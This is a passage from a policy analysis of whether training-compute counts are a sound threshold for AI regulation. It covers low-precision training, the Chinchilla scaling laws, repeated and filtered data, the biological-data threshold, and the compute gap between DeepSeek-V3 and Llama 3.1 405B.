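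Peak speeds also overstate the time saved, because a chip spends part of its time moving data and doing work that stays in higher precision. *Dory1.0-4B* reports that 4-bit training was only about 20% faster overall than 16-bit training, although chips with native support for the format run it at least four times as fast at peak. The average operation therefore took about 17% less chip time, not the 75% or more implied by peak speeds. The hypothetical run drops below 10^26 only if 8-bit work is more than 2.5 times as fast as 16-bit work. Rubin's peak ratio is well above that, but the ratio a developer achieves in practice may not be.

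Prices differ between types of training too. In NVIDIA's (2026) benchmark results from November, Rubin was twice as fast per chip as the GB300 at pretraining DeepSeek-V3, a large Chinese model, but only 1.4 times as fast at reinforcement learning on another model, Qwen 3.5. If each benchmark involves the same operations on both chips, this reinforcement learning became about 40% more expensive relative to this pretraining in one chip generation. A law with price weights would have to specify a chip, a date and a type of training. Otherwise, two developers could train identical models and get different totals.

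### Weights in export law

American export controls provide a legal precedent for weighting by bits. Since October 2023, they have rated AI chips by Total Processing Performance, a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. If a chip supports several formats, the format with the highest product sets its rating. Chips rated 4,800 or more need a licence for export to China and various other countries. The A100's 16-bit speed gives it a rating of 312 × 16, or 4,992, just over the limit. The measure was still in use in January 2026, when the Commerce Department began to consider licences for China case by case for some chips rated below 21,000.

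Weighting operations by their number of bits matches their prices only if halving the bits exactly doubles the speed. This is true of the H100, which performs about 1,000 trillion 16-bit or 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second. Multiplying trillions of operations per second by bits gives about 16,000 in both cases. On Rubin, the same calculation gives 64,000 for 16-bit operations and 140,000 for 8-bit ones, because halving the bits more than doubles the speed.

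Export controls limit how much computing power a buyer gets, so it makes sense to rate a chip by its capacity. Lawmakers, however, use training compute to predict what a model will be able to do. The precedent shows that a government can administer weights, but not that half is the right weight for an 8-bit operation in training.

Erben and colleagues advise regulators to count all formats equally, because models trained with the same number of operations differ only marginally in capability. They make an exception for BitNet, a design with 1-bit parameters that replaces most multiplications with additions. Because its operations use about 38 times less energy, they suggest lowering the 6 in the rule of thumb to as little as 0.16. But that figure is a price weight, with energy as the price, rather than a count of operations. Removing every multiplication would still leave the additions, so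 counting operations could lower the 6 only to about 3. With 0.16, a run of 10^26 operations by the ordinary rule would register as 2.7 × 10^24, below even the European threshold.

### What a low-precision operation teaches

The separability theorem can also justify a single total, regardless of prices. If an 8-bit operation improves the model as much as a 16-bit one, the two are interchangeable and the plain count is right. Several research groups have tested this by training the same model in two number formats and comparing the pretraining loss.

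Kumar and colleagues trained 465 small language models at various precisions and fitted a formula for the loss:

L = A·N_eff^(−α) + B·D^(−β) + E, where N_eff = N(1 − e^(−P/γ))³

N is the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens and P the number of bits. N_eff is the effective number of parameters, because in this formula rounding makes a model behave as if it were smaller. The other symbols are fitted constants. The formula includes a cube because rounding affects three parts of the calculation: the parameters, the intermediate values and the mechanism that relates different parts of a text. In the study, 7 or 8 bits gave the lowest loss for a given amount of bit-weighted compute. Below 4 bits, a developer would need a model more than four times as large to make up for the rounding.

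Even in this formula, the right weight for an 8-bit operation relative to a 16-bit one depends on the size of the model and the amount of training data. If rounding makes a model behave as if it were 10% smaller, a developer can compensate by adding 11% more parameters, which raises the operation count by 11%. But a developer who has to keep the model small can only add text. If the model has already seen a lot of text for its size, adding more helps little, so the count has to rise much further.

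These models had at most 1.7 billion parameters, and later work has revised the results. *QuEST* (2025) introduced a better training method and found that the best precision was around 4 bits. *Scaling Laws for Floating Point Quantization Training* (2025) found that the earlier formula predicted low-precision results poorly, and that adding data at low precision eventually makes a model worse. Beyond that point, an extra operation would have negative value.

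The evidence for 8-bit training at larger scales is reassuring. Before using FP8 for DeepSeek-V3, the Chinese company DeepSeek compared 8-bit with 16-bit training on models with 16 billion and 230 billion parameters, according to *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025). The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) puts the relative difference in loss below 0.25%. To get this result, DeepSeek's programmers gave small groups of numbers their own scale factors and added up the products in higher precision, because the chips' 8-bit circuits kept too few digits. *To FP8 and Back Again* (2024) takes the need for this custom software as a sign that earlier 8-bit methods weren't stable enough to save money.

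Four-bit training has advanced quickly but still gives slightly worse results than 8-bit training. In 2025 NVIDIA trained a 12-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens in NVFP4, a 4-bit format. *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* reports that the model's loss was less than 1% above that of an 8-bit version for most of the run, and slightly more than 1.5% above it by the end. The 4-bit model scored 62.58% on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, compared with 62.62% for the 8-bit model, but it scored about three points lower on coding.

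*Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes a much larger 4-bit run, also by NVIDIA, of a model that uses 55 billion parameters per token and trained on 20 trillion tokens. To check whether 4-bit training had damaged the model, the researchers took copies at three points in training and continued each in 16-bit for 74 billion tokens. The main run's loss averaged less than 0.4% above that of the copies. This may understate the damage, because a copy that switches to 16-bit late could still be worse than a model trained in 16-bit from the start. The last copy almost eliminated the gap, but training had become unstable in both formats by then, so that result is weak evidence about the effect of precision.

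### From loss to operations

A 1.5% difference in loss can represent a lot of compute. In another experiment, NVIDIA trained an 8-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens in different number formats. Compared with the 16-bit version, loss was about 1.5% higher in NVFP4 and about 2.5% higher in MXFP4, a rival 4-bit format with coarser scale factors. The MXFP4 model needed 36% more tokens to match the NVFP4 model, so one percentage point of loss was equivalent to about a third more training. At the same rate, closing the 1.5-point gap between NVFP4 and 16-bit would take nearly 60% more tokens, which would make each NVFP4 operation about 63% as effective as a 16-bit operation.

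*What Matters for NVFP4 Training?* (Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues, 2026) used an improved method with the same type of model and the same number of tokens, and reduced the difference to below 1.2%, which raises the figure to about 69%. DeepSeek's 0.25% would correspond to 93% for an 8-bit operation. These conversions are rough, especially the last, because the exchange rate between loss and data varies between models and usually gets worse as the data grows.

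They are still precise enough to settle the hypothetical case. At 93%, its 8-bit operations are equivalent to 9.3 × 10^25 16-bit ones, and the total is 1.53 × 10^26. The plain count of 1.6 × 10^26 is much closer to this than either weighted count. The run would fall below the threshold only if an 8-bit operation did less than 40% of the work of a 16-bit one, and no experiment with a workable method suggests a figure that low. If the first part of the run had used NVFP4 instead, the total would be about 1.2 or 1.3 × 10^26. Weighting by bits would give 8.5 × 10^25 and weighting by Rubin's prices would give 7.1 × 10^25, both of which would wrongly put the model below the threshold.

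Weighting operations by price would also hide the gains from lower-precision training. A developer with enough Rubin chip time for 10^26 16-bit operations could, at peak speeds, run 4.4 × 10^26 8-bit operations instead. The 8-bit run would provide roughly four times as much useful training, but the price-weighted total would stay at 10^26, while a plain count would rise to 4.4 × 10^26.

### Where one-for-one substitution fails

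The experiments kept some operations in higher precision. NVIDIA kept about 16% of the main layers of its 12-billion-parameter model in 16-bit, along with other sensitive parts of the calculation. When Agrusa and colleagues converted every layer of their 8-billion-parameter model to 4-bit, training broke down after about 300 billion tokens. When they kept the last 15% of the network in 16-bit, training ran to a trillion tokens.

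A 4-bit operation can replace a 16-bit one in most of the network, but in a few layers the switch can ruin the training run. Developers have a strong incentive to convert only the operations that work at 4 bits, because a failed run wastes far more than the extra conversions would save. A plain count of operations relies on developers choosing the right ones to convert, much as the composite commodity theorem relies on buyers who optimise.

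The value of a low-precision operation also depends on the rest of the training method, which separability doesn't allow. NVIDIA's method uses random rounding for the gradients, the values that determine which way each parameter moves. A value of 2.2 becomes 2 four times in five and 3 one time in five, so the errors cancel out on average, whereas ordinary rounding would always lose the 0.2. Without this step, the 12-billion-parameter model trained worse. The order of operations also matters. Switching to 16-bit near the end recovers much of the lost quality, so early 4-bit operations are worth more in a run that finishes in 16-bit.

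Short experiments can also mislead. Agrusa and colleagues found that weaker 4-bit methods often looked better at first, and that the ranking didn't settle until well past 150 billion tokens. There is less evidence on reinforcement learning, but *Dissecting Outlier Dynamics in LLM NVFP4 Pretraining* (2026) reports results within 2% of 16-bit when the model trains in 4-bit and generates its attempts in 8-bit.

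The Nemotron run took 6.6 × 10^24 operations by the rule of thumb, which is two-thirds of the European threshold and about a fifteenth of the American one. NVIDIA called it the largest demonstration of stable 4-bit training so far. Most of the 4-bit results also come from NVIDIA, which sells the chips. Giving operations equal weight regardless of number format is well supported for 8-bit pretraining, but doing so for 4-bit operations in a run of 10^26 is an extrapolation from smaller runs.

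Counting every operation equally, whatever its precision, gives developers a mild incentive to use higher precision. A developer who wants the best model just below a threshold has reason to use 16-bit throughout, because each operation then improves the model slightly more. The gain over 8-bit is perhaps 8%, and training could take twice the chip time or more, so few would bother.

### Counting from the chips or from the model

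Even if every operation has the same weight, someone has to count them. Erben and colleagues describe two methods. The architecture-based method uses the rule of thumb and needs no information about chips or formats. The hardware-based method multiplies four quantities:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed × training time × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of peak speed that the chips achieve on useful work, usually 20 to 60% for language models. For 23 models whose developers disclosed enough information for both methods, the two estimates differed by a factor of 1.4 on average.

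An inspector working from billed chip-hours has to use the hardware method. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposes requiring cloud companies to identify customers who use enough compute for a frontier model, and the companies would have to use the same method. Converting chip-hours into operations requires knowing the number format, because a chip's peak speed depends on it.

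Suppose the hypothetical developer rents 10,000 Rubin chips and achieves 40% utilisation. The 8-bit part takes about 17 days and the 16-bit part 43. An inspector who knows only that the chips ran for 60 days at 40% utilisation would estimate 8.3 × 10^25 operations if they assumed 16-bit throughout, or 3.6 × 10^26 if they assumed 8-bit. The lower figure equals the price-weighted total, since both convert chip time into operations at the 16-bit speed. On H100s, the two estimates would differ only by a factor of two.

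Erben and colleagues recommend assuming the smallest number format when several models share chips and can't be told apart in the logs. This is cautious, but on Rubin it could more than double the count. For ordinary cases, they suggest the harmonic mean of the two methods' estimates, which is closer to the lower one. With 8.3 × 10^25 from the chips and 1.6 × 10^26 from the architecture, this gives 1.09 × 10^26, just above the threshold. It would be better to find out why the estimates disagree, because averaging a correct figure with one based on the wrong format only reduces the error.

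The two methods are also not fully independent. Developers usually calculate utilisation from tokens processed per second and operations per token, which they derive from the architecture. If the developer supplies the utilisation figure, the hardware estimate therefore partly repeats the architecture estimate. An outsider who has to guess utilisation between 20 and 60% faces a threefold uncertainty, even before considering the number format.

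Outsiders' estimates of unpublished models have the same weakness. Vladimir Nesov writes in a comment on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) that he had guessed 3 × 10^26 8-bit operations for some of Anthropic's Claude models. When the company disclosed lower totals, he considered a figure four times smaller, based on half as much hardware and 16-bit instead of 8-bit training. Each change halved the estimate.

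## Equal compute, different model sizes and data

Two training runs can use the same chips, the same number format and the same number of operations and still produce models of different quality, because one developer spends the operations on a larger model and the other on more text. The best-known example comes from Google's AI company DeepMind. In 2021 it presented Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters that had trained on 300 billion tokens. A year later, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, described Chinchilla, which had a quarter of the parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. They gave both models the same budget, about 5.76 × 10^23 operations. (The rule of thumb gives 5.0 × 10^23 for Gopher and 5.9 × 10^23 for Chinchilla.)

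Chinchilla clearly outperformed Gopher on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, scoring 67.6% to Gopher's 60.0%. It did better in 51 subjects and worse in four. A panel of forecasters had expected the best score to rise by about six points between June 2022 and June 2023, so dividing the same compute differently between model size and data achieved more than a year of expected progress. The researchers also changed the procedure that adjusts the parameters and slightly altered the mix of text, so the gain may not be due entirely to the change in model size and data. They warn that Chinchilla, which was trained on four times as much text, may have seen more of the test material, though they think this matters less for MMLU than for tests of text prediction.

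DeepMind chose Gopher's proportions in line with earlier research, which had advised developers with ten times the compute to make the model 5.5 times larger and use only 1.8 times as much text. Most large models of the time trained on about 300 billion tokens, whatever their size. The composite commodity theorem assumes that buyers choose the best mix, but most of the industry chose a poor mix of model size and data because the published advice was wrong.

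### The best split of a budget

To find a better split, Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They then fitted a formula for pretraining loss:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even an ideal model would have, because text is not perfectly predictable. The second term is the extra loss from a limited number of parameters, and the third is the extra loss from a limited number of training tokens.

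A developer with a budget of C operations wants the lowest L that satisfies 6ND = C. Making the model 1% larger means using about 1% less text, which lowers the second term by α percent and raises the third by β percent. At the best split, these two changes cancel out:

α × A/N^α = β × B/D^β

Combined with 6ND = C, this determines both quantities:

N = G × (C/6)^(β/(α+β)) and D = (1/G) × (C/6)^(α/(α+β)), where G = (αA/βB)^(1/(α+β))

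Putting these back into the formula gives the lowest loss that C operations can achieve:

L\*(C) = E + K × C^(−αβ/(α+β))

K depends only on the fitted constants. N and D have dropped out, so anyone who knows C can calculate the loss. L\* has the same role as U\* in the composite commodity theorem, and compute is a sufficient statistic for loss. But this holds only if all developers are trying to get the lowest loss from a given training budget and their text and algorithms are similar enough to share the same constants.

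The original constants were wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the data points from the colours in a published chart and refitted the formula. The original constants implied that developers should use about 70 tokens per parameter, although Chinchilla itself used 20. The error arose mainly because the fitting program had stopped too early. The refit gives E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658, and implies about 20 tokens per parameter. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) confirms that the practical advice holds. The formula is still an approximation. *Skaling* (2026) proposes a formula in which size and data interact, which roughly halves the error within the fitted range on one large set of runs.

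With the refitted constants, the best use of 10^25 operations is a model with 312 billion parameters trained on 5.3 trillion tokens. Its predicted loss is 1.912, which is 0.095 above the unavoidable part. Ten times more compute would reduce that gap by about a third. These figures are large extrapolations, because the largest training runs used to fit the formula took less than 5 × 10^22 operations.

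### Smaller models on more text

Suppose a developer makes the model k times smaller than the optimum and trains it on k times as much text. The operation count stays the same, but the avoidable part of the loss is multiplied by

0.513 × k^0.348 + 0.487 × k^(−0.366)

For k = 10 this is 1.35, because the extra text doesn't fully make up for having fewer parameters. The table shows four ways to use exactly 10^25 operations. The last column gives the size of an optimal run that would reach the same loss.

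| Parameters | Tokens | Tokens per parameter | Loss | Equivalent optimal run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 312 billion | 5.3 trillion | 17 | 1.912 | 10^25 |
| 156 billion | 10.7 trillion | 68 | 1.915 | 8.4 × 10^24 |
| 70 billion | 24 trillion | 340 | 1.925 | 4.7 × 10^24 |
| 31 billion | 53 trillion | 1,700 | 1.945 | 1.8 × 10^24 |

Halving the model's size worsens the result only slightly, as one would expect near the best mix. But the model that is ten times smaller does only as well as an optimal run with 18% of its compute. This percentage is the same for any budget. It also doesn't depend much on the disputed fit, since the original constants give 20%. The 18% may be too high, however. Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, trained 47 models with up to 10,000 tokens per parameter. They found that quality kept improving, but that formulas fitted at ordinary ratios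 overestimate how much the extra tokens help.

Developers train small models on so much text because small models are cheaper to run. A finished model performs about two operations per parameter for each token it processes. If a model has N parameters, is trained on D tokens, and processes S tokens for users over its lifetime, each additional parameter adds 6D operations in training and 2S in use, while each additional training token adds 6N. Counting use as well as training therefore multiplies the price of a parameter relative to a training token by 1 + S/(3D). This factor is 1 for a laboratory that never runs its model after training and can be much higher for a company with a popular chatbot. The two developers face different relative prices, which violates a condition of the composite commodity theorem.

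An optimally trained model with 131 billion parameters and 2.3 trillion training tokens could match the loss of the 31-billion-parameter model. Training the smaller model takes 8.2 × 10^24 more operations, but it then uses 2 × 10^11 fewer operations for each token it processes. Its total compute is therefore lower after about 41 trillion tokens, which 100 million people using 4,000 tokens a day each would reach in a little over three months. Sardana and colleagues find that developers who expect around a billion requests should already train smaller models for longer than the Chinchilla-optimal amount. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) finds that extra training is also compute-optimal when a model answers each question several times.

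Developers have moved in the same direction. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, the ratio of training tokens to parameters has grown 3.1-fold a year since 2022 among models whose parameters are public. Recent ones used about 20 times the ratio that Chinchilla's developers recommended, which is close to the third row of the table. An optimal run could have reached the same loss as a run at that ratio with about half the compute. Some small models have even higher ratios. Google's Gemma 2 9B trained on almost 900 tokens per parameter, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) puts Meta's Llama 3 8B at about 1,900.

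Larger models have tended to stay closer to the optimal ratio of tokens to parameters. Epoch AI's data table lists 26 tokens per parameter for NVIDIA's Nemotron-4 340B and 96 for Alibaba's Qwen2-72B, both from June 2024. By the refitted formula, optimal runs could match these models with 98% and 78% of their compute, respectively. A fivefold gap is possible, but it was not typical of the runs closest to the thresholds.

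This kind of variation causes only one type of error in a compute threshold, which is that it covers some weaker models. L\*(T) is the lowest loss that any split of T operations can reach, so a first filter based on the most efficient runs won't miss a capable model because of how its compute was split. But a 31-billion-parameter model trained with 1.1 × 10^25 operations is above the European threshold, while an optimal model trained with 9 × 10^24 is below it and has a lower loss. The small model might still deserve attention because more people can afford to run it, but the training count doesn't measure that.

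### Reading the same text again

Few developers have 53 trillion tokens of good text, so most may have to use the same text several times. The rule of thumb counts a token every time the model trains on it. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) compared runs with the same compute but different amounts of unique text. Up to about four passes over the same text worked nearly as well as using new text. With more passes, extra operations reduced the loss less and less, and eventually not at all. The 31-billion-parameter model could therefore make four passes over 13 trillion tokens with little harm, but 53 passes over one trillion would waste much of the compute.

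Bryant (2026), in *Practical Scaling Laws*, separates the tokens a model processes, T, from the different tokens available, D:

L = E + (L₀ − E) × h/(1 + h), where h = a/N^α + b/T^β + c × N^γ/D^δ

L₀ is the loss of a model that has learned nothing, and the other letters are fitted constants (with different values from before). Training compute is now 6NT, which doesn't include D, but the loss still depends on D through the last term of h. This term represents overfitting, in which a model that is large for its data learns peculiarities of the training text that don't help it predict new text. Two developers can therefore train models of the same size for the same number of operations and get different losses because one had more text.

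A regulator couldn't correct for this by giving repeated tokens a fixed discount, because the right discount would depend on both the model and the dataset. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) finds that repeated tokens still help a model learn but also cause a penalty that grows faster than the ratio of model size to unique text. *Larger Datasets Can Be Repeated More* (2025) shows, in theory and in experiments with language models, that a larger dataset can be repeated more times. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) describes compute, data and model size as three possible bottlenecks. The operation count is a good guide to loss only when compute is the bottleneck.

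### Better and worse text

New tokens also differ in how much they improve a model. Li, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *DataComp-LM*, set up a competition between training sets that held the models and training methods fixed. *Scaling Laws Revisited* (2025) adds a measure of data quality to the usual formulas, which assume text of constant quality. It also cites evidence that carefully selecting text can improve a model as much as adding compute.

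Suppose one developer's text is so good that each token is as useful for training as two ordinary ones. If this developer trains a 312-billion-parameter model with 10^25 operations, the refitted formula predicts the same loss as an optimal run with 1.9 × 10^25 operations on ordinary text. The legal count is still 10^25, as it would be if the developer had used ordinary text.

The value of good text also depends on how much compute a developer has. A strict filter removes poor documents but leaves less text, so a developer with a lot of compute has to repeat what remains. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) finds that with enough compute and limited data, not filtering at all can work best. Besiroglu and colleagues also cite a finding by Bi and others that developers with better text should use fewer tokens per parameter. The trade-off between model size and amount of text therefore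 depends on a third input, text quality, which violates separability.

### Hazardous knowledge at equal compute

In all these cases, the text made a model better or worse overall. Developers can also choose text so that a model learns less about one dangerous subject, with little effect on its other abilities. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested this by training several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. Each model trained on 550 billion tokens and used about 3.14 × 10^22 operations. (The rule of thumb gives 2.3 × 10^22. The difference is mostly because the software repeated some calculations to save memory.)

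The researchers listed technical terms from papers on hazardous biology. Their strict filter removed every document that contained at least two of these terms, about 8% of documents in the main stage of training and 9% in a shorter final stage. To keep the token count equal, they trained the filtered models on some of the remaining text twice. Another model used the strict filter in the main stage and a milder one in the final stage, where a small language model checked the flagged documents and restored the harmless ones. Even the filtering that used the most compute added less than 1% to the training compute.

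The table compares these two models with an unfiltered one. The hazardous-biology questions come from the WMDP-Bio benchmark, from which the researchers removed questions that models could answer by guessing from the options. In the cloze version, the researchers measure the probability the model assigns to each answer separately, without showing it the options together. Random guessing would score about 25% on both versions.

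| Test | No filter | Strict filter | Strict, then milder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous biology, multiple choice | 43.0% | 35.4% | 34.0% |
| Hazardous biology, cloze | 36.3% | 24.4% | 26.8% |
| MMLU | 44.9% | 43.2% | 44.8% |
| Average of MMLU and three other general tests | 56.0% | 55.5% | 57.9% |

The model in the last column scored lower on hazardous biology than the unfiltered model but had a higher average on the general tests. Most of that advantage came from one test, predicting the last word of a passage, so it may not indicate greater general capability. But even if the two models are equally capable overall, their hazardous knowledge differs greatly, and the operation count can't reflect that. This weakens the last link in Heim and Koessler's argument, from capability to risk.

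The missing knowledge was also hard to restore. The researchers trained the filtered models on about 300 million tokens of hazardous-biology papers, and the models still did not readily learn the material. By the rule of thumb, this training took about 1.3 × 10^19 operations, or 0.04% of the original training compute. The researchers acknowledge that this isn't much training in absolute terms and that a determined attacker could do more, but they think good data on dangerous subjects would be harder to obtain than the compute.

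A more basic limit of filtering is that the filtered models could still answer well when the researchers gave them a passage containing the answer, so a model with a search tool could find some of what the filter had removed. The tests also measured factual knowledge rather than the ability to plan or carry out an attack. General capability still matters for planning and carrying out an attack, and compute predicts general capability better than it predicts knowledge of one subject.

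Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, expressed the effect of filtering as lost compute. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. They filtered the training data by removing either whole medical documents or only the medical tokens. For each filtered model, they calculated how much compute an unfiltered one would need to reach the same loss on medical text.

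For the largest model, removing tokens was equivalent to dividing compute by more than 7,000, while removing documents was equivalent to dividing it by about 30. Training a model of this size at 20 tokens per parameter takes about 4 × 10^20 operations, so after token filtering it was about as capable in medicine as an unfiltered model trained with roughly 6 × 10^16. It scored around chance on two medical exams, with no noticeable loss in biology or other subjects. The effect also grew with scale. If that continued in larger models, the operation count would be even less useful for predicting a filtered model's ability in a particular subject. But nobody has shown that the effect holds at 10^25 operations, and the largest model here was tiny by current standards.

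### The lower line for biological data

Biden's executive order had already treated operations on one kind of data differently. For models trained "using primarily biological sequence data" (Federal Register, 2023), meaning sequences of DNA, RNA and proteins, it set a threshold of 10^23 operations, a thousand times lower than the general one. *Breaking Down the Biden AI EO*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, explains the concern that someone could use biological models to design new pathogens or toxins, or to alter a dangerous sequence slightly so that companies that make DNA to order don't recognise it.

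The order set more than one threshold, which implies that the same number of operations can carry different risks depending on the data.

Hooker cites the protein model xTrimoPGLM as already above the lower threshold. Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives* counts more than a dozen other models within a factor of ten of that threshold. Compute for biological models had been growing eight- to tenfold a year, and at that rate the successor to a model at a tenth of the threshold would exceed it in about a year.

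The word "primarily" left a large gap in the order's coverage. Epoch AI estimates that public databases contain about 7 billion protein sequences, and notes that a general model trained with 10^25 operations could include all of them as a minority of its data. If the average sequence is 200 tokens long and the whole run uses 10 trillion tokens, the proteins make up 14% of the data and account for 1.4 × 10^24 operations, fourteen times the biological threshold. The order wouldn't have covered this model, because its data was mostly text and its total was below 10^26 operations, but it would have covered a pure protein model trained with a tenth as many biological operations. Galactica, a 120-billion-parameter science model from 2022, is a smaller, real example. It trained partly on protein and gene databases and used more than 10^23 operations, but most of its data was not biological.

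A weighted total could close this gap by counting each biological operation as a thousand ordinary ones. But a general model trained with 10^25 operations would then exceed 10^26 even if only about 1% of its data was biological, so the threshold might cover many ordinary models. A smaller weight would cover fewer ordinary models but miss some specialised ones that the order was meant to catch. Any weight also assumes that the danger of biological data doesn't depend on what else a model learns. This seems unlikely, because a model that understands both proteins and laboratory manuals could be more useful to an attacker than two models that each understand one.

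Distinguishing between types of data also makes a threshold harder to enforce. An inspector can't tell from chip-hours whether a model was trained on proteins or novels. To apply the lower threshold, the inspector would have to examine the dataset and decide whether to measure "primarily" by documents, tokens or operations.

The biological threshold lapsed with the order, and California's law has only the general threshold. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* notes that the United States still has no overarching law on biosafety and biosecurity. In July 2026, the White House issued a policy on high-risk life sciences research. According to Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026), the policy applies when researchers plan to make or modify a dangerous biological agent that they designed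 on a computer. It doesn't prohibit purely computational work, including the development of biological models, unless an "entity of concern" is involved.

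## Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek-V3: similar scores, eleven times the compute

Training runs near the thresholds seldom wasted more than half of their compute through an unusual split between model size and amount of training text. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024, and DeepSeek-V3, released that December, differ by much more than this factor of two. They got similar scores on standard tests, but Meta used more than eleven times as many operations to train its model.

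Anyone can work out both totals from published figures. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's technical report, gives 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion training tokens. The rule of thumb turns these into 3.8 × 10^25 operations, which is also the total Meta published. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them on each token, and it trained on 14.8 trillion tokens:

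6 × 3.7 × 10^10 × 1.48 × 10^13 ≈ 3.3 × 10^24

Llama 3.1 405B's training compute was almost four times the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP, while DeepSeek-V3's was a third of it.

The chip-hours are consistent with these totals. In *DeepSeek v3*, the software developer Simon Willison compares 30.84 million chip-hours for Llama with 2.788 million for DeepSeek-V3, again a factor of eleven. Dividing operations by chip-hours gives 330 to 340 trillion operations a second per chip for both models, about a third of an H100's 16-bit peak.

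The DeepSeek total counts only the parameters active for each token, as *ÜberWeb* (2026) does for mixture-of-experts models. Putting all 671 billion parameters into the formula would give 6.0 × 10^25 operations and rank DeepSeek-V3 above Llama. The lower figure is right because the laws count operations, and parameters that are inactive for a token add none.

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* compares the two models on the same tests:

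| Test | Llama 3.1 405B | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|
| Loss on held-out text, after pretraining (lower is better) | 0.542 | 0.548 |
| MMLU, after pretraining | 84.4% | 87.1% |
| MMLU, finished model | 88.6% | 88.5% |
| MMLU-Pro, finished model | 73.3% | 75.9% |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA), finished model | 51.1% | 59.1% |
| Competition mathematics (MATH), finished model | 73.8% | 90.2% |

The last rows make DeepSeek-V3 look somewhat more compute-efficient than it is, because DeepSeek also trained it on the outputs of a separate reasoning model whose compute isn't in the total. The first two rows, which avoid this problem, show Llama slightly ahead at predicting text and DeepSeek-V3 slightly ahead on the exam.

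### How a sparse model saves operations

DeepSeek-V3 is a sparse model, or mixture of experts. A language model passes each token through dozens of layers, and in a dense model most of a layer's parameters belong to one large network that processes every token. A sparse model instead has many smaller networks, called experts. A routing calculation scores the experts for each token and sends the token to those with the highest scores. In most of its layers, DeepSeek-V3 chooses eight of 256 experts for each token and adds one that handles every token, so the other 248 do no arithmetic for that token.

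In *Towards Greater Leverage* (2025), Tian, Chen and colleagues at Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company, measured how much compute this saves. They trained over 300 models with up to 28 billion parameters. In their main test, a sparse model that used 0.85 billion of its 17.5 billion parameters per token slightly outperformed a dense model with 6.1 billion. Both trained on the same trillion tokens. By the rule of thumb, the dense model took 3.7 × 10^22 operations to train and the sparse one took 5.1 × 10^21, about a seventh as many.

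The saving grew with the size of the run. With the constants that Tian and colleagues fitted, a design like the one they tested saves a factor of roughly

7 × (C/10^22)^0.1

where C is the training budget. At DeepSeek-V3's 3.3 × 10^24 operations this gives about 12, close to the actual gap of 11.5. The match is partly luck, since the runs behind the formula took at most 3 × 10^20 operations, one ten-thousandth of DeepSeek's total. But it does suggest that sparsity alone could account for most of the gap.

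Sparsity also changes the best split of compute between model size and training text. At 10^20 operations, the fits of Tian and colleagues imply that the best sparse model does about a third fewer operations per token than the best dense one and trains on about 50% more text. This violates the condition of the separability theorem, because the trade-off between model size and text depends on the architecture, which is outside the group.

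Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* credits DeepSeek with better routing and two other techniques. In an ordinary sparse model, the router may send so many tokens to a few experts that the others learn little. The usual remedy is a penalty that spreads the tokens out but slightly harms the model. DeepSeek instead raises the scores of underused experts until the router picks them more often. It also trained the model to predict the token after next as well as the next one, so that it learned more from the same text. The third technique compresses the record that a model keeps of earlier tokens, which mainly saves memory when the model is in use. Training in 8-bit precision saved chip time but didn't reduce the number of operations. DeepSeek describes its training text only as diverse and of high quality, so outsiders can't tell how much of the compute gap comes from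 better data.

Meta chose a dense model over a sparse one because it expected training to be more stable. It accepted extra operations in exchange for lower risk, so it had a sensible reason not to choose the mix that the composite commodity theorem assumes. Sparse models also have a drawback that the operation count leaves out, since the chips running DeepSeek-V3 must hold all 671 billion parameters in memory.

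### Effective compute

Effective compute puts such differences in efficiency into a single factor:

effective compute = A × C

C is the operation count, and A is the efficiency of the developer's methods relative to a reference method. With Llama 3.1 405B as the reference, A is about 11 for DeepSeek-V3.

If A rises over time but is the same for every developer and every size of run, compute still ranks models from the same date correctly. A legislature can then keep the threshold's original meaning by dividing it by A. An article that Epoch AI published with writers from Google DeepMind describes better pretraining algorithms this way. If better algorithms were the only change, regular updates to the threshold would be enough.

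If A differs between developers, updating the threshold is not enough. To catch DeepSeek-V3, the threshold would have to be at or below 3.3 × 10^24 operations. It would also catch Meta's smaller Llama 3.1 70B, whose 70 billion parameters and roughly 15 trillion training tokens imply 6.3 × 10^24 operations. That model scored 66.4% on MMLU-Pro, nine points below DeepSeek-V3, despite using almost twice as many operations.

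The factor A can also grow with the size of the run. If every developer uses the same method, a single threshold still works, because a larger run still gives a better model. But one factor can then no longer correct several thresholds. The formula for sparse models gives a saving by a factor of about 9 at the old biological threshold of 10^23, 14 at the European threshold and 18 at the American one. As long as some developers still train dense models, no single threshold is right for both designs.

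A simple equation shows when A depends on scale. Researchers often describe capability as a straight line in the logarithm of compute:

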